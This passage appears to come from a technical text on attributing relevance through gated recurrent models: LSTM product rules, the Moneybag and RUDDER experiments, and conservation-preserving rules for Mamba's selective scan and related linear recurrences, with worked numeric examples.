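and activation functions pass relevance through unchanged. The bias appears in both $z_j$ and $\bar z_j$ and drops out, so a linear map loses nothing to it.

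According to Arras and colleagues, DeepLIFT was not designed for multiplicative connections. Poerner and colleagues extended it to gated networks by treating the gates as weights (the signal-take-all rule) and using all-zero embeddings as the baseline. In the LSTM's backward equations, they replaced each candidate, memory, output and embedding with its difference from the baseline and left the gates at their actual values. The resulting scores performed about as well as LRP's in their tests.

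Leaving the gates alone opens a new leak, because the gates in the baseline run have other values. The memory changes by

$$c_t - \bar c_t = f_t(c_{t-1} - \bar c_{t-1}) + i_t(g_t - \bar g_t) + (f_t - \bar f_t)\,\bar c_{t-1} + (i_t - \bar i_t)\,\bar g_t$$

and the backward pass hands out only the first two terms. Take $f_t = 0.9$, $i_t = 0.9$, $c_{t-1} = 0.8$ and $g_t = 0.6$ on the real text, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same quantities on the baseline. The memory differs by 1.07, of which the first two terms explain 0.99. The other 0.08, about 7% of the relevance, is the effect of the gates on content that was already there in the baseline run, and no unit receives it.

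No relevance leaks if the memory cell stays at zero throughout the baseline run. With zero embeddings, this happens when the candidate has no bias, because every $\bar g_t$ and $\bar c_t$ is then zero. DeepLIFT's scores then equal LRP's with $\epsilon = 0$. So on an LSTM the two methods differ only in how they handle the biases. LRP assigns them part of the relevance, while DeepLIFT includes their effect in the baseline, which becomes nonzero.

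### Software

The reference code, *lrp for lstm*, implements signal-take-all in NumPy for a bidirectional LSTM that classifies film reviews, and includes Gradient × Input for comparison. According to its documentation, it is easy to extend to unidirectional LSTMs. The documentation also points to a TensorFlow 2.1 version by Alexander Warnecke that processes batches on a GPU. Poerner and colleagues adapted the reference code for their own LRP implementation, which they published with their experiment scripts. Both codebases date from when LSTMs dominated language processing.

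General-purpose libraries offer less support for LSTMs. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, has an LRP class with default rules for linear, two-dimensional convolution, pooling and batch-normalization layers, and for ReLU, tanh and dropout. It has none for LSTM or GRU layers and raises an error on any layer type without a rule, though users can attach their own. The rule set in tdhook, adapted from the libraries Zennit and LXT, covers activations, pooling, batch normalization, convolutions and linear layers, but not recurrent layers.

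Captum would still not propagate relevance correctly through an LSTM cell written out by hand. It checks for rules on a model's layers, so it would accept a cell made of linear layers with its gates and products written as plain tensor operations. PyTorch would then apply the ordinary derivative at each product, and the scores would not be conserved. Captum can return the difference between the output and the sum of the scores, which would reveal the error.

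In a PyTorch forum thread on LRP, a user reports getting it to work for an LSTM by defining operations with the normal forward computation and an LRP rule in the backward pass. The recursion for $q$ suggests a shorter route, with the detach operation and no custom backward code:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= a_t \odot \left[\frac{\tanh(a_t)}{a_t}\right]_{\text{cst}}\\
c_t &= [f_t]_{\text{cst}} \odot c_{t-1} + [i_t]_{\text{cst}} \odot g_t\\
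h_t &= [o_t]_{\text{cst}} \odot c_t \odot \left[\frac{\tanh(c_t)}{c_t}\right]_{\text{cst}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forward values stay the same, and Gradient × Input on this cell equals LRP with signal-take-all and $\epsilon = 0$. This requires a cell written out step by step, because PyTorch's built-in LSTM layer doesn't expose its gates. To check the code, one can set $b_g$ and the output bias to zero; the token scores must then sum to the output.

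## What is missed when gates receive no relevance

Detaching the gates makes the token scores add up to the output, but a token that acts only by opening or closing a gate scores zero. Suppose a film review praises the acting, continues with "but", and complains about the plot. The praise puts 1.0 into a memory cell. The forget gate drops to 0.1 at "but" and is 1 at every other word. The complaint adds −0.5, so the cell ends at −0.4. "But" writes nothing to the cell itself, so it scores zero even though it reduced the praise's contribution from 1.0 to 0.1.

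| Part of the review | Share of the final memory (signal-take-all) | Fall in the memory if we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "but" | 0 | −0.9 |
| Complaint | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The shares correctly describe where the memory's content came from. They are a poor guide to what the output depends on, because removing "but" has the largest effect and turns a negative memory into a positive one.

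A relevance score of exactly zero is probably rare in a trained LSTM, because most tokens also write something to the memory and can influence later candidates through $h_{t-1}$, and they receive relevance on those paths. Their scores still omit their effect on the gates and don't show how large the omission is. Checking conservation doesn't reveal it either, since the shares in the table already sum to −0.4.

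### The Moneybag experiment

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes an experiment in which an agent moves left or right along a one-dimensional grid with a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent has already collected the moneybag, and all rewards arrive at the end of the episode, which is one complete run. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the return, the episode's total reward, from the sequence of steps. Each step has four binary features: whether the agent collected the moneybag, whether it collected a coin, whether it moved left, and whether it moved right.

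This LSTM had no forget or output gate. Its candidate depended only on the current step, and its input gate depended only on the memory cells' previous outputs. The moneybag could therefore affect later coins only by being stored in memory and then opening an input gate. The trained network did store the moneybag, and the stored value switched on a coin counter through the input gate.

With signal-take-all, the coins received relevance and the moneybag received none. With the proportional and half rules, the moneybag and the moves that led to it also received relevance. In a second episode, coins collected without the moneybag correctly received no relevance, since they added nothing to the return.

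To see how relevance reaches the moneybag, suppose the counter's input gate is $\sigma(6m - 3)$, where $m$ is the output of the cell that stores the moneybag. The gate is 0.95 when $m = 1$ and 0.05 when $m = 0$, so the moneybag makes a coin count about 20 times as much. Now let $m = 1$ and let one coin's contribution to the counter have a relevance of 1. Signal-take-all assigns all of it to the coin. The half rule assigns 0.5 to the coin and 0.5 to the gate. The gate's input is 3, with 6 from the moneybag cell and −3 from the bias, so the epsilon rule divides the gate's 0.5 into 1.0 for the moneybag cell and −0.5 for the bias.

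Some relevance ends up on the bias, so it is not assigned to any step of the episode. The researchers found that conservation was incomplete when relevance passed through the gates, though only a small amount was trapped in the cell. They traced this mainly to the input gate at the first step. That gate receives no earlier outputs, so any relevance that reaches it stays on the bias.

The same chapter reports that the half and proportional rules are close to useless on standard LSTMs, and the design of the Moneybag network probably explains why they do better there. The network has no forget gates, so a stored value doesn't lose half its relevance at every step. Its candidate is a scaled sigmoid, which is never negative, so contributions can't cancel in the memory and the split of relevance at the memory sum is more stable. The experiment is good evidence that signal-take-all can miss a decisive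 event, because the moneybag clearly matters in this task. It is weaker evidence for the other rules, since the published results are plots of individual episodes from one purpose-built network.

Signal-take-all can also fail on a standard LSTM. The rule worked well when the chapter's arithmetic models had a single memory cell, but its scores got worse with more cells. The researchers suspect that the larger models also used their gates to store the numbers, and they note that this can happen on addition tasks too if all the inputs are positive.

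Two cells can store a number $n$ through their gates alone. Suppose both candidates equal the same constant, supplied by the bias, and the input gates are $\sigma(0.4n)$ and $\sigma(-0.4n)$. For $n = 0.8$ the gates are 0.579 and 0.421, so the difference between the two cells is proportional to 0.159, almost exactly $0.2n$. The network has stored the number accurately, but signal-take-all sends all the relevance through the candidates to their biases and none to the number.

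### LSTM cells redesigned for attribution

One remedy is to change the model. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes three simplified cells. In all three, the candidate reads only the current input and can't be negative:

$$g_t = \alpha\,\sigma(U_g x_t + b_g), \qquad \alpha \in \{2, 3, 4\}$$

In the cells that keep an input gate, the gate reads only $h_{t-1}$, so a token can't set the gate at its own step.

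| Cell | Equations | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing memory | $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, $\;h_t = o_t \odot \beta\tanh(c_t)$ | Contributions don't decay or cancel | Erasing or correcting what a cell holds |
| No forget or output gate | $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, $\;h_t = \beta\tanh(c_t)$ | Later inputs can't erase or hide a contribution | Also holding content back until it is needed |
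| No gates | $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$, $\;h_t = \beta\tanh(c_t)$ | No products, so no product rule to choose | Also letting context decide what to store |

Here $\beta$ is 1, 2 or 4. In the first two cells, step $t$ contributes a share $i_t g_t / c_T$ of the final memory. Every share lies between 0 and 1, and an early step counts as much as a late one that wrote the same amount. A model that has to weigh evidence for and against a class needs separate cells for the two.

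A memory that can only grow also accumulates small contributions from irrelevant steps, which the chapter calls the drift effect. Negative biases on the candidate and the input gate reduce it. With $\alpha = 3$ and both biases at −1, a step with no other input adds $3 \times 0.27 \times 0.27 = 0.22$. After 100 such steps the cell state is 22, and the tanh saturated long before that. With both biases at −3, each step adds 0.007, for a total of 0.7 after 100 steps.

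The Moneybag experiment used the second cell, so the moneybag was still missed even without the forget and output gates. Removing them did confine the problem to the multiplication by the input gate, where a different rule can assign relevance to the event.

Only the third cell removes the problem altogether, but its final memory is a plain sum of one term per step, so it ignores the order of the steps. It would give the same prediction whether two coins came before or after the moneybag, if the steps were otherwise identical. The chapter argues that such cells can still solve sequential problems because different cells can specialize in different time steps. That would require the input to carry some information about time, unless the output layer also reads earlier steps.

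The researchers expect their simplified LSTMs to solve the same problems as a standard one, possibly with more memory cells, but leave a proper study of what they can represent to future work. Even if they can, redesigning the cell does not help explain an LSTM that has already been trained.

### RUDDER and delayed rewards

The Moneybag task comes from reinforcement learning, where credit for gate-like events matters in practice. An agent that gets its reward only at the end of an episode has trouble learning which actions earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions, then redistributes the reward over the steps according to each step's contribution to the prediction.

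They considered LRP and integrated gradients for this, but preferred a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the final return at every step, and a step's contribution is the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

The contributions add up to the last prediction because the intermediate terms cancel. Any difference between that prediction and the actual return becomes an extra reward at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward in this way leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the contributions are inaccurate. They object to LRP and integrated gradients because both use information from later in the sequence, so the reward for an action would depend on what happened afterward and would vary more.

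This method credits each step with the change in the LSTM's prediction, so it would give credit to a moneybag without any rule for products. Suppose the LSTM predicts a return of 1 at the start, because the agent often misses the bag, and 3 once the agent has it. The step that collects the bag then gets 2. If the agent goes on to collect coins for a return of 4, the later steps share only the remaining 1, because the LSTM had already predicted most of the return. LRP scores describe how the network computed its last prediction, whereas these differences show when the prediction changed. The method also needs a model that gives a meaningful prediction at every step, which a classifier trained only on whole texts may not do.

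Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, using an LSTM without forget and output gates. In one task, the agent can defuse a bomb, which half the time earns a large reward at the end, or run away from it and collect small immediate rewards. RUDDER needed fewer episodes than every competing method in all three tasks, at every delay tested. Its advantage over some of them appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

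On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, gave less consistent gains. Compared with the algorithm alone, RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and had the higher final score in 29 games against 23. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time. The paper reports considerable gains on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which were selected for their delayed rewards. The limitations it lists are that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that redistribution can create spurious rewards.

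These results support redistributing rewards, but they don't test any product rule, because the experiments used prediction differences. Some later methods don't use attribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps, and others that learn a reward for each step by fitting the sum of the rewards to the return.

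### Selection parameters in Mamba

Mamba raises the same issue because its selection parameters act as gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants in the backward pass, which removes the terms that come from the parameters' dependence on the input. These terms make up the conservation residual and cause the double counting, but they are also the only terms that contain a token's effect on the parameters. If a token's large step size makes the model erase its state, the earlier tokens that were erased rightly score close to zero, but the token that caused the erasure is scored only for what it added to the state.

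A Mamba model could solve the Moneybag task by erasing the previously collected coins when the moneybag appears. It could also store the moneybag in one layer and use it in the next layer to raise $B_t$ for later coins. This takes two layers because $B_t$ depends only on $u_t$, not on the scan's own state. With the selection parameters detached, the moneybag would get no relevance for either effect.

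*Beyond State Capacity* gives experimental evidence that inputs affect the output of trained Mamba models through the selection gates. In a retrieval test, the model had to find the digits of a target entry among distractors, and a flag inside the target entry raised its accuracy. When the researchers copied the gate values of the target digits from the flagged prompt into the unflagged one, accuracy rose to that of the flagged prompt. Copying in the other direction removed the flag's benefit. Rescaling the same gates in the unflagged prompt could bring accuracy close to perfect or close to zero. The flag's benefit therefore ran through the gates, and an attribution method that detaches them assigns the flag no relevance along that path.

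At least one recent method does assign relevance to the selection parameters. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, adapt DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that runs selective scans over an image in four directions. The baseline is a reference image. With bars again marking baseline values, the method splits the change in a product $ab$ as

$$R_a = (a - \bar a)\,\frac{b + \bar b}{2}, \qquad R_b = (b - \bar b)\,\frac{a + \bar a}{2}$$

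times a factor from the layers above. The two shares add up to $ab - \bar a \bar b$. This is the split that integrated gradients give for a single product, so the reference again decides how much the gate gets, anywhere from the half rule to signal-take-all.

When a token erases more than the reference does, $A_t < \bar A_t$. In the product $A_t h_{t-1}$, its step size therefore receives negative relevance for the positive content it removed. The method also passes relevance to the step size for its role in writing new content, and to $B_t$ and $C_t$.

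Kakati and Puhan compared it with MambaLRP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on 1,000 held-out images. In a deletion test that replaced pixels with the mean color, its $\Delta A^F$ was 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. With blurred pixels instead, its lead nearly disappeared on the smaller model, and the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger one.

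Even this small lead can't be credited to the gates. On the images used for tuning, the new method's best score with a mean-color reference was 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. It scored higher than MambaLRP, at 4.10, only when the researchers averaged the explanations over four random-noise references.

Their own intervention test checks the gate scores more directly. They set the selection parameters of one block to their reference values, measured how far the class logit fell, and compared the drop with the relevance the method had assigned to selection in that block. The rank correlation ranged from −0.12 to −0.01, depending on the reference. For the content written to the state, it was 0.29 to 0.39, which is still modest. Selection had negative relevance in nine of the 14 blocks, but these correlations give little reason to think that this reflects its effect on the prediction.

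Some mismatch is unavoidable because intervening on one factor of a product removes the whole joint effect, while the method assigns that factor only part of it. Parameters taken from a noise image may also push the network into states it never reaches on real images. When the image and reference differed very little, relevance and intervention effects agreed to within 0.14%, which suggests that the mismatch comes from interactions between factors rather than a programming error.

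The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Both VMamba models have a state of size one and no output gate, and Kakati and Puhan leave larger states, gated variants and other selective state-space models to future work. Their results therefore don't establish how relevance for selection parameters would behave in a Mamba language model.

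## Relevance propagation through Mamba's selective scan

Mamba's selective scan computes each state as the sum of $A_t h_{t-1}$ and $B_t u_t$. The coefficients $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input, so Gradient × Input also sends relevance through them, and the total relevance entering a step no longer equals the total leaving it. If the coefficients were fixed, the epsilon rule would divide the relevance between the two terms exactly. Proposition 4.2 of the NeurIPS 2024 paper by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gives the size of the mismatch for one step of the scan.

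### Two groups of units with equal relevance

Checking conservation requires an upper and a lower group of units, where the upper group depends only on the lower one and the lower group affects the output only through the upper one. The natural grouping for step $t$, with $h_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ above and $u_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ below, does not quite meet these conditions. The output $y_{t-1} = C_{t-1} h_{t-1}$ also depends on $u_{t-1}$, which Mamba uses to compute $C_{t-1}$ and which is in neither group, so some relevance would go to $u_{t-1}$ and be missing from the comparison.

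Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fix this by storing a copy of the current input in the state:

$$
h'_t = \begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ u_t \end{pmatrix}, \quad
A'_t = \begin{pmatrix} A_t & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
B'_t = \begin{pmatrix} B_t \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \quad
C'_t = \begin{pmatrix} C_t & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Multiplying out $A'_t h'_{t-1} + B'_t u_t$ gives $h_t$ in the upper part and $u_t$ in the lower part, and $C'_t h'_t$ is still $C_t h_t$. The layer computes the same output as before, but $C_{t-1}$ is now a function of the enlarged state at step $t-1$. The two groups are then properly separated, and conservation requires (dropping the primes)

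$$R(u_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1})$$

### The residual from the selection parameters

With Gradient × Input, the relevance of a unit $z$ is $z\,\delta(z)$, where $\delta(z)$ is the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to $z$. Let $\theta_t = (A_t, B_t, C_{t-1})$ be the parameters that connect the two groups. The chain rule gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta(u_t) &= \delta(h_t)\,B_t + \delta(\theta_t)\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial u_t}\\
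\delta(h_{t-1}) &= \delta(h_t)\,A_t + \delta(y_{t-1})\,C_{t-1} + \delta(\theta_t)\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Now multiply the first line by $u_t$ and the second by $h_{t-1}$, and add them. The terms with $\delta(h_t)$ combine to $\delta(h_t)(A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t)$, which is $\delta(h_t)\,h_t$, the relevance of $h_t$. The term with $\delta(y_{t-1})$ is the relevance of $y_{t-1}$. What remains is the conservation residual $\varepsilon_t$:

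$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_t &= R(u_t) + R(h_{t-1}) - R(h_t) - R(y_{t-1})\\
&= \delta(\theta_t)\left(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial u_t}\,u_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,h_{t-1}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Every term in the residual $\varepsilon_t$ contains the derivative of a selection parameter with respect to the input. If a state-space model uses the same coefficients for every input, these derivatives are zero and Gradient × Input conserves relevance. In Mamba, $C_{t-1}$ is a linear function of the input. Without a bias, its part of the residual equals $R(y_{t-1})$, because Gradient × Input counts the relevance of a product twice, once through each factor.

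Adding up the equation over the sequence cancels the relevance of the intermediate states:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(u_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \varepsilon_t$$

(The last residual, at $T+1$, covers only $C_T$.) Each token therefore adds its own residual in every layer, and small residuals can add up. Suppose a state entry with $A = -1$ holds a value for 100 tokens, and each of these tokens raises the argument of the softplus by 1 above its bias, to −4.6, which makes the step size 0.01. About 37% of the value survives. Gradient × Input gives each later token a score of about −0.01 times the surviving contribution, because its input raised the step size and so erased a little of the value. Together these scores total about −1 times the contribution. They cancel the positive score of the token that wrote the value, so the sum of the scores omits the stored value almost entirely.

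### Holding the selection parameters constant

The repair is to detach all three parameters:

$$h_t = [A_t]_{\text{cst}}\,h_{t-1} + [B_t]_{\text{cst}}\,u_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{cst}}\,h_t$$

The forward values don't change and $\varepsilon_t$ disappears. For this one input, the scan is now a linear recurrence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe it as a localized non-selective state-space model, although its coefficients still differ from step to step and would be different for another text. Removing this rule lowered the deletion-test scores more than removing any of their other rules for the Mamba block.

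The equivalent LRP rules divide relevance in proportion to the terms of each sum. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight from state entry $i$ at step $t-1$ to state entry $j$ at step $t$, $b_{ij}$ the weight from input $i$ to state entry $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the weight from state entry $i$ to output $j$ at step $t-1$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(h_{t-1,i}) &= \sum_j \frac{h_{t-1,i}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} h_{t-1,i'}\,c_{i'j}}\,R(y_{t-1,j}) + \sum_j \frac{h_{t-1,i}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} h_{t-1,i'}\,a_{i'j} + \sum_{i'} u_{t,i'}\,b_{i'j}}\,R(h_{t,j})\\
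R(u_{t,i}) &= \sum_j \frac{u_{t,i}\,b_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} u_{t,i'}\,b_{i'j} + \sum_{i'} h_{t-1,i'}\,a_{i'j}}\,R(h_{t,j})
\end{aligned}
$$

The denominators are just $y_{t-1,j}$ and $h_{t,j}$. A state entry collects relevance from the output at its own step and from the next state. Mamba's $A_t$ is diagonal and the scan treats each coordinate of $u_t$ separately, so for one coordinate with state entries $n$ the rules reduce to

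$$
R(h_{t-1,n}) = \frac{C_{t-1,n}\,h_{t-1,n}}{y_{t-1}}R(y_{t-1}) + \frac{A_{t,n}\,h_{t-1,n}}{h_{t,n}}R(h_{t,n}), \qquad
R(u_t) = \sum_n \frac{B_{t,n}\,u_t}{h_{t,n}}R(h_{t,n})
$$

This is the LSTM's memory rule with $A_t$ as the forget gate and $B_t$ as the input gate. Mamba has no counterpart to the relevance that an LSTM returns through $h_{t-1}$ to the candidate, so the closed form is exact within one scan. If only the last output carries relevance, token $t$ receives the fraction

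$$\frac{C_T\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}A_k\Big)B_t\,u_t}{y_T}$$

of it. An implementation doesn't need to evaluate these fractions. Gradient × Input on the detached scan gives the same scores in one backward pass and never divides by a state close to zero. Implementations of Mamba usually add a skip term $D u_t$ to the output, with $D$ fixed after training. That term is linear, so it needs no new rule.

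*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of image classifiers with human gaze, describes the same treatment for Mamba-based vision models. Relevance then flows only along what the paper calls the value path. The term comes from attention but also fits the newer recurrent layers, which have explicit keys and values.

### A scan with two tokens

Consider a scan with one state entry, $h_1 = u_1$ and

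$$h_2 = a_2 h_1 + u_2, \qquad a_2 = \sigma(-u_2)$$

with $h_2$ as the output. Let $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2$. Then $a_2 = 0.119$ and the output is 2.119. The derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $a_2$, and the derivative with respect to $u_2$ is $1 - h_1 a_2(1 - a_2) = 0.895$.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.119 | 1.790 | 1.909 |
| Constant selection parameters | 0.119 | 2.000 | 2.119 |
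| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.283 | 1.836 | 2.119 |
| Fall in output when the token is zero | 0.119 | 1.619 | 1.738 |

The Gradient × Input scores sum to 0.210 less than the output, a gap equal to the residual $h_1 \times \frac{\partial a_2}{\partial u_2} \times u_2$. When $a_2$ is held constant, the scores sum to the output.

The second token's conserving score is 2, but removing the token lowers the output by only 1.619. Setting $u_2$ to zero removes the 2 that the token wrote, but it also raises $a_2$ to 0.5, so the first token contributes 0.5 instead of 0.119. The conserving score leaves out the difference of 0.381, which the second token had erased. Integrated gradients account for some of this erasure, and their scores are also complete. But they give the first token 0.283, more than twice what reached the output, because $a_2$ is larger than its final value along most of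 the path from zero.

A larger first token makes the disagreement worse. With $u_1 = 8$, the output is 2.954, and the constant-parameter scores are 0.954 for the first token and 2 for the second. The second token gets the higher score even though removing it raises the output by 1.046, to 4.

### Where the step size enters

The step size $\Delta_t$ affects both terms of the recurrence, through $A_t$ and $B_t$. The special case that Gu and Dao use to compare selection with gating shows how these two effects interact:

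$$h_2 = (1 - \sigma(u_2))\,h_1 + \sigma(u_2)\,u_2$$

With $h_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2$, the output is 1.881. The sum of the scores depends on which coefficient we detach.

| Detached | Sum of scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.091 | +0.210 |
| $A_2$ only | 2.301 | +0.420 |
| $B_2$ only | 1.671 | −0.210 |
| $A_2$ and $B_2$ | 1.881 | 0 |

A larger step size erases more of the old state and writes more of the new input, so the two residuals have opposite signs and partly cancel. Detaching only $A_2$ doubles the error, so a partial fix can be worse than none. Because of the cancellation, a small total residual doesn't show that an implementation handles the parameters correctly.

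The pseudocode in the appendix of the MambaLRP paper discretizes first and then detaches $A_t$ and $B_t$ as they enter the scan. This blocks every path back to $\Delta_t$ and $\tilde B_t$, including the path through their product in $B_t$. Detaching $\Delta_t$ and $\tilde B_t$ before the discretization would have the same effect, since the matrix $A$ is the same for every input. Kakati and Puhan describe MambaLRP the second way, as holding the step size $\Delta_t$, $\tilde B_t$ and $C_t$ constant.

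The paper's equations hold $C_t$ constant along with $A_t$ and $B_t$, but its pseudocode does not detach $C_t$. Copying the pseudocode literally would double the sum of the scores. In the previous example, suppose the output is $y_2 = C_2 h_2$ with $C_2 = 0.5\,u_2 = 1$. With only $A_2$ and $B_2$ detached, the scores are 0.119 and 3.642, which sum to twice the output, 1.881.

The experiments probably did detach $C_t$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the output for Mamba-130M on film reviews and found that their method largely restored conservation. They attribute the remaining gap to biases, and doubling at the readout of every layer would have left a much larger gap. One can test any implementation by running one scan on random inputs with no skip term, starting the backward pass from its last output, and summing the scores. The sum should equal the output.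 If it is twice the output, $C_t$ is probably still attached.

Relevance can also be conserved without holding the step size constant. In VMamba, the term that enters the state is a product of three input-dependent factors, $\Delta_t \tilde B_t u_t$. Kakati and Puhan divide the change in this product relative to a reference image among the factors. The part caused by changing one factor alone goes to that factor, the part that requires two factors to change is split equally between them, and the part that requires all three is split equally among them. For this single product, the resulting shares are the Shapley values. They equal the average of the half rule's results over the three ways of grouping the factors into pairs, so they do not depend on the choice of grouping, as repeated use of the half rule does.

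Suppose the step size is 0.5, $\tilde B_t$ is 2 and the input is 3, and their reference values are 0.25, 2 and 0. The product rises from 0 to 3. The input receives 2.25 of this increase, the step size receives 0.75, and $\tilde B_t$ receives nothing because it didn't change. If the step size and $\tilde B_t$ were treated as constants, the input would receive all 3. Both attributions sum to the full increase, so the choice between them depends on whether the explanation should credit a token for setting the step size.

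### Other linear recurrences

Many newer recurrent layers fit the general form of Chen and colleagues, $S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t$ with output $q_t S_t$. The state $S_t$ is a matrix, $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ the value and $q_t$ the query. Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$q_t S_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big(q_t\,F_t F_{t-1}\cdots F_{j+1}\,k_j^\top\big)\,v_j$$

The bracket is a scalar that, like an attention weight, measures how strongly step $t$ reads the value from step $j$. Mamba's repair treats the scan's input $u_t$ as the signal, and its counterpart here is $v_t$. The same repair therefore detaches $F_t$, $k_t$ and $q_t$ but not the values. The layer is then linear in the values, and relevance is conserved from its output back to them.

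The table applies this to five designs. For Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, it follows the equations that *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to enlarge the state of trained models. xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, has two kinds of cell.

| Layer | Recurrence | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t k_t^\top v_t$, with $\alpha_t = \exp(-\Delta_t e^{A})$ | $\alpha_t, \Delta_t, k_t, q_t$ |
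| Gated linear attention | $S_t = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t$ | $\alpha_t, k_t, q_t$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t^\top k_t)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t^\top v_t$ | $\alpha_t, \beta_t, k_t, q_t$ |
| RWKV-7 | $S_t = \big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - (a_t \odot \kappa_t)^\top \kappa_t\big)S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t$ | $w_t, a_t, \kappa_t, k_t, q_t$ |
| xLSTM, matrix cell | $S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + i_t k_t^\top v_t$ | $f_t, i_t, k_t, q_t$, normalizer |
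| xLSTM, scalar cell | $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$ | $f_t, i_t$, normalizer |

The last column is a derivation, not a summary of experiments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their method, MambaLRP, on first-generation Mamba language models and on Vision Mamba, an image classifier. They expect the rules to apply to other models with similar components, and name Mamba-2 as an example. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) later compared methods for tracing how tokens interact in Mamba models, but ran MambaLRP only on Mamba-1, noting that it "is only defined for Mamba-1". Nothing in the Mamba-2 recurrence prevents extending the rules to it. The recurrence has the same products and a simpler decay, with one number per head (one of several parallel copies of the recurrence) instead of one for each state entry.

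Conservation is easier to extend to Mamba-2 than faithfulness is. *Beyond State Capacity* reports gate-patching experiments on Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, so the influence lost by detaching $\Delta_t$ matters in the Mamba-2 layer too.

Within a layer, detaching the key changes only how relevance spreads over the dimensions of each position's vector, because the key and value at step $j$ come from the same position. This can matter in lower layers. Detaching the query can also change how relevance is divided between positions, because the query comes from the position that reads the state, while the state holds values from that position and all earlier ones. In a prompt that ends with a question, the question may determine $q_t$, and therefore which stored value the model retrieves, but it receives no relevance for this in that layer.

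Applying the half rule to the product $q_t S_t$ would give the query a share of the relevance. Detaching the bracket in the unrolled equation corresponds to CP-LRP in Transformers. Achtibat and colleagues outperformed CP-LRP with a method that gives attention weights half of the relevance. That result makes the half rule worth trying here, but it may not hold for Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared detaching with the half rule at Mamba's output gate but did not try splitting relevance inside the scan.

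Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 add a complication because they erase selectively. Gated DeltaNet removes part of what the state holds under the current key before it writes the new value. Suppose a key of length 1 already stores the value 4, and a later token has the same key and the value 2, with $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.75$. The state keeps 1 from the old value and adds 1.5, giving 2.5. The constant-parameter scores are 1 for the earlier token and 1.5 for the later one. Without the later token, the state would still hold 4, so the later token gets a positive score even though it lowers the result. Such overwriting is routine in this layer because its update is designed to replace old values. RWKV-7 uses a separate key $\kappa_t$ for the removal, so a token can erase one entry while writing to another.

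The xLSTM cells also divide by a normalizer. In the scalar cell, $n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t$ accumulates the gates just as $c_t$ accumulates gated candidates, and the output is $o_t \odot c_t / n_t$. We can hold $n_t$ constant, which leaves each candidate with its proportional share of $c_t$. We need to do the same for the matrix cell's normalizer. The scalar cell's gates and candidates depend on $h_{t-1}$, as in an LSTM, so relevance also flows back through the previous output and the full LSTM backward pass applies. Signal-take-all would also detach the output gate $o_t$ in both cells.

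Lightning Attention, which Chen and colleagues chose for their hybrid model HypeNet, needs less modification because each head has a fixed decay $\gamma$, which leaves nothing to detach in $F_t$. Its output is still a product of three input-dependent factors, the query, key and value. If all three are linear in the input without biases, the output is homogeneous of degree 3, and by Euler's theorem the Gradient × Input scores sum to three times the output.

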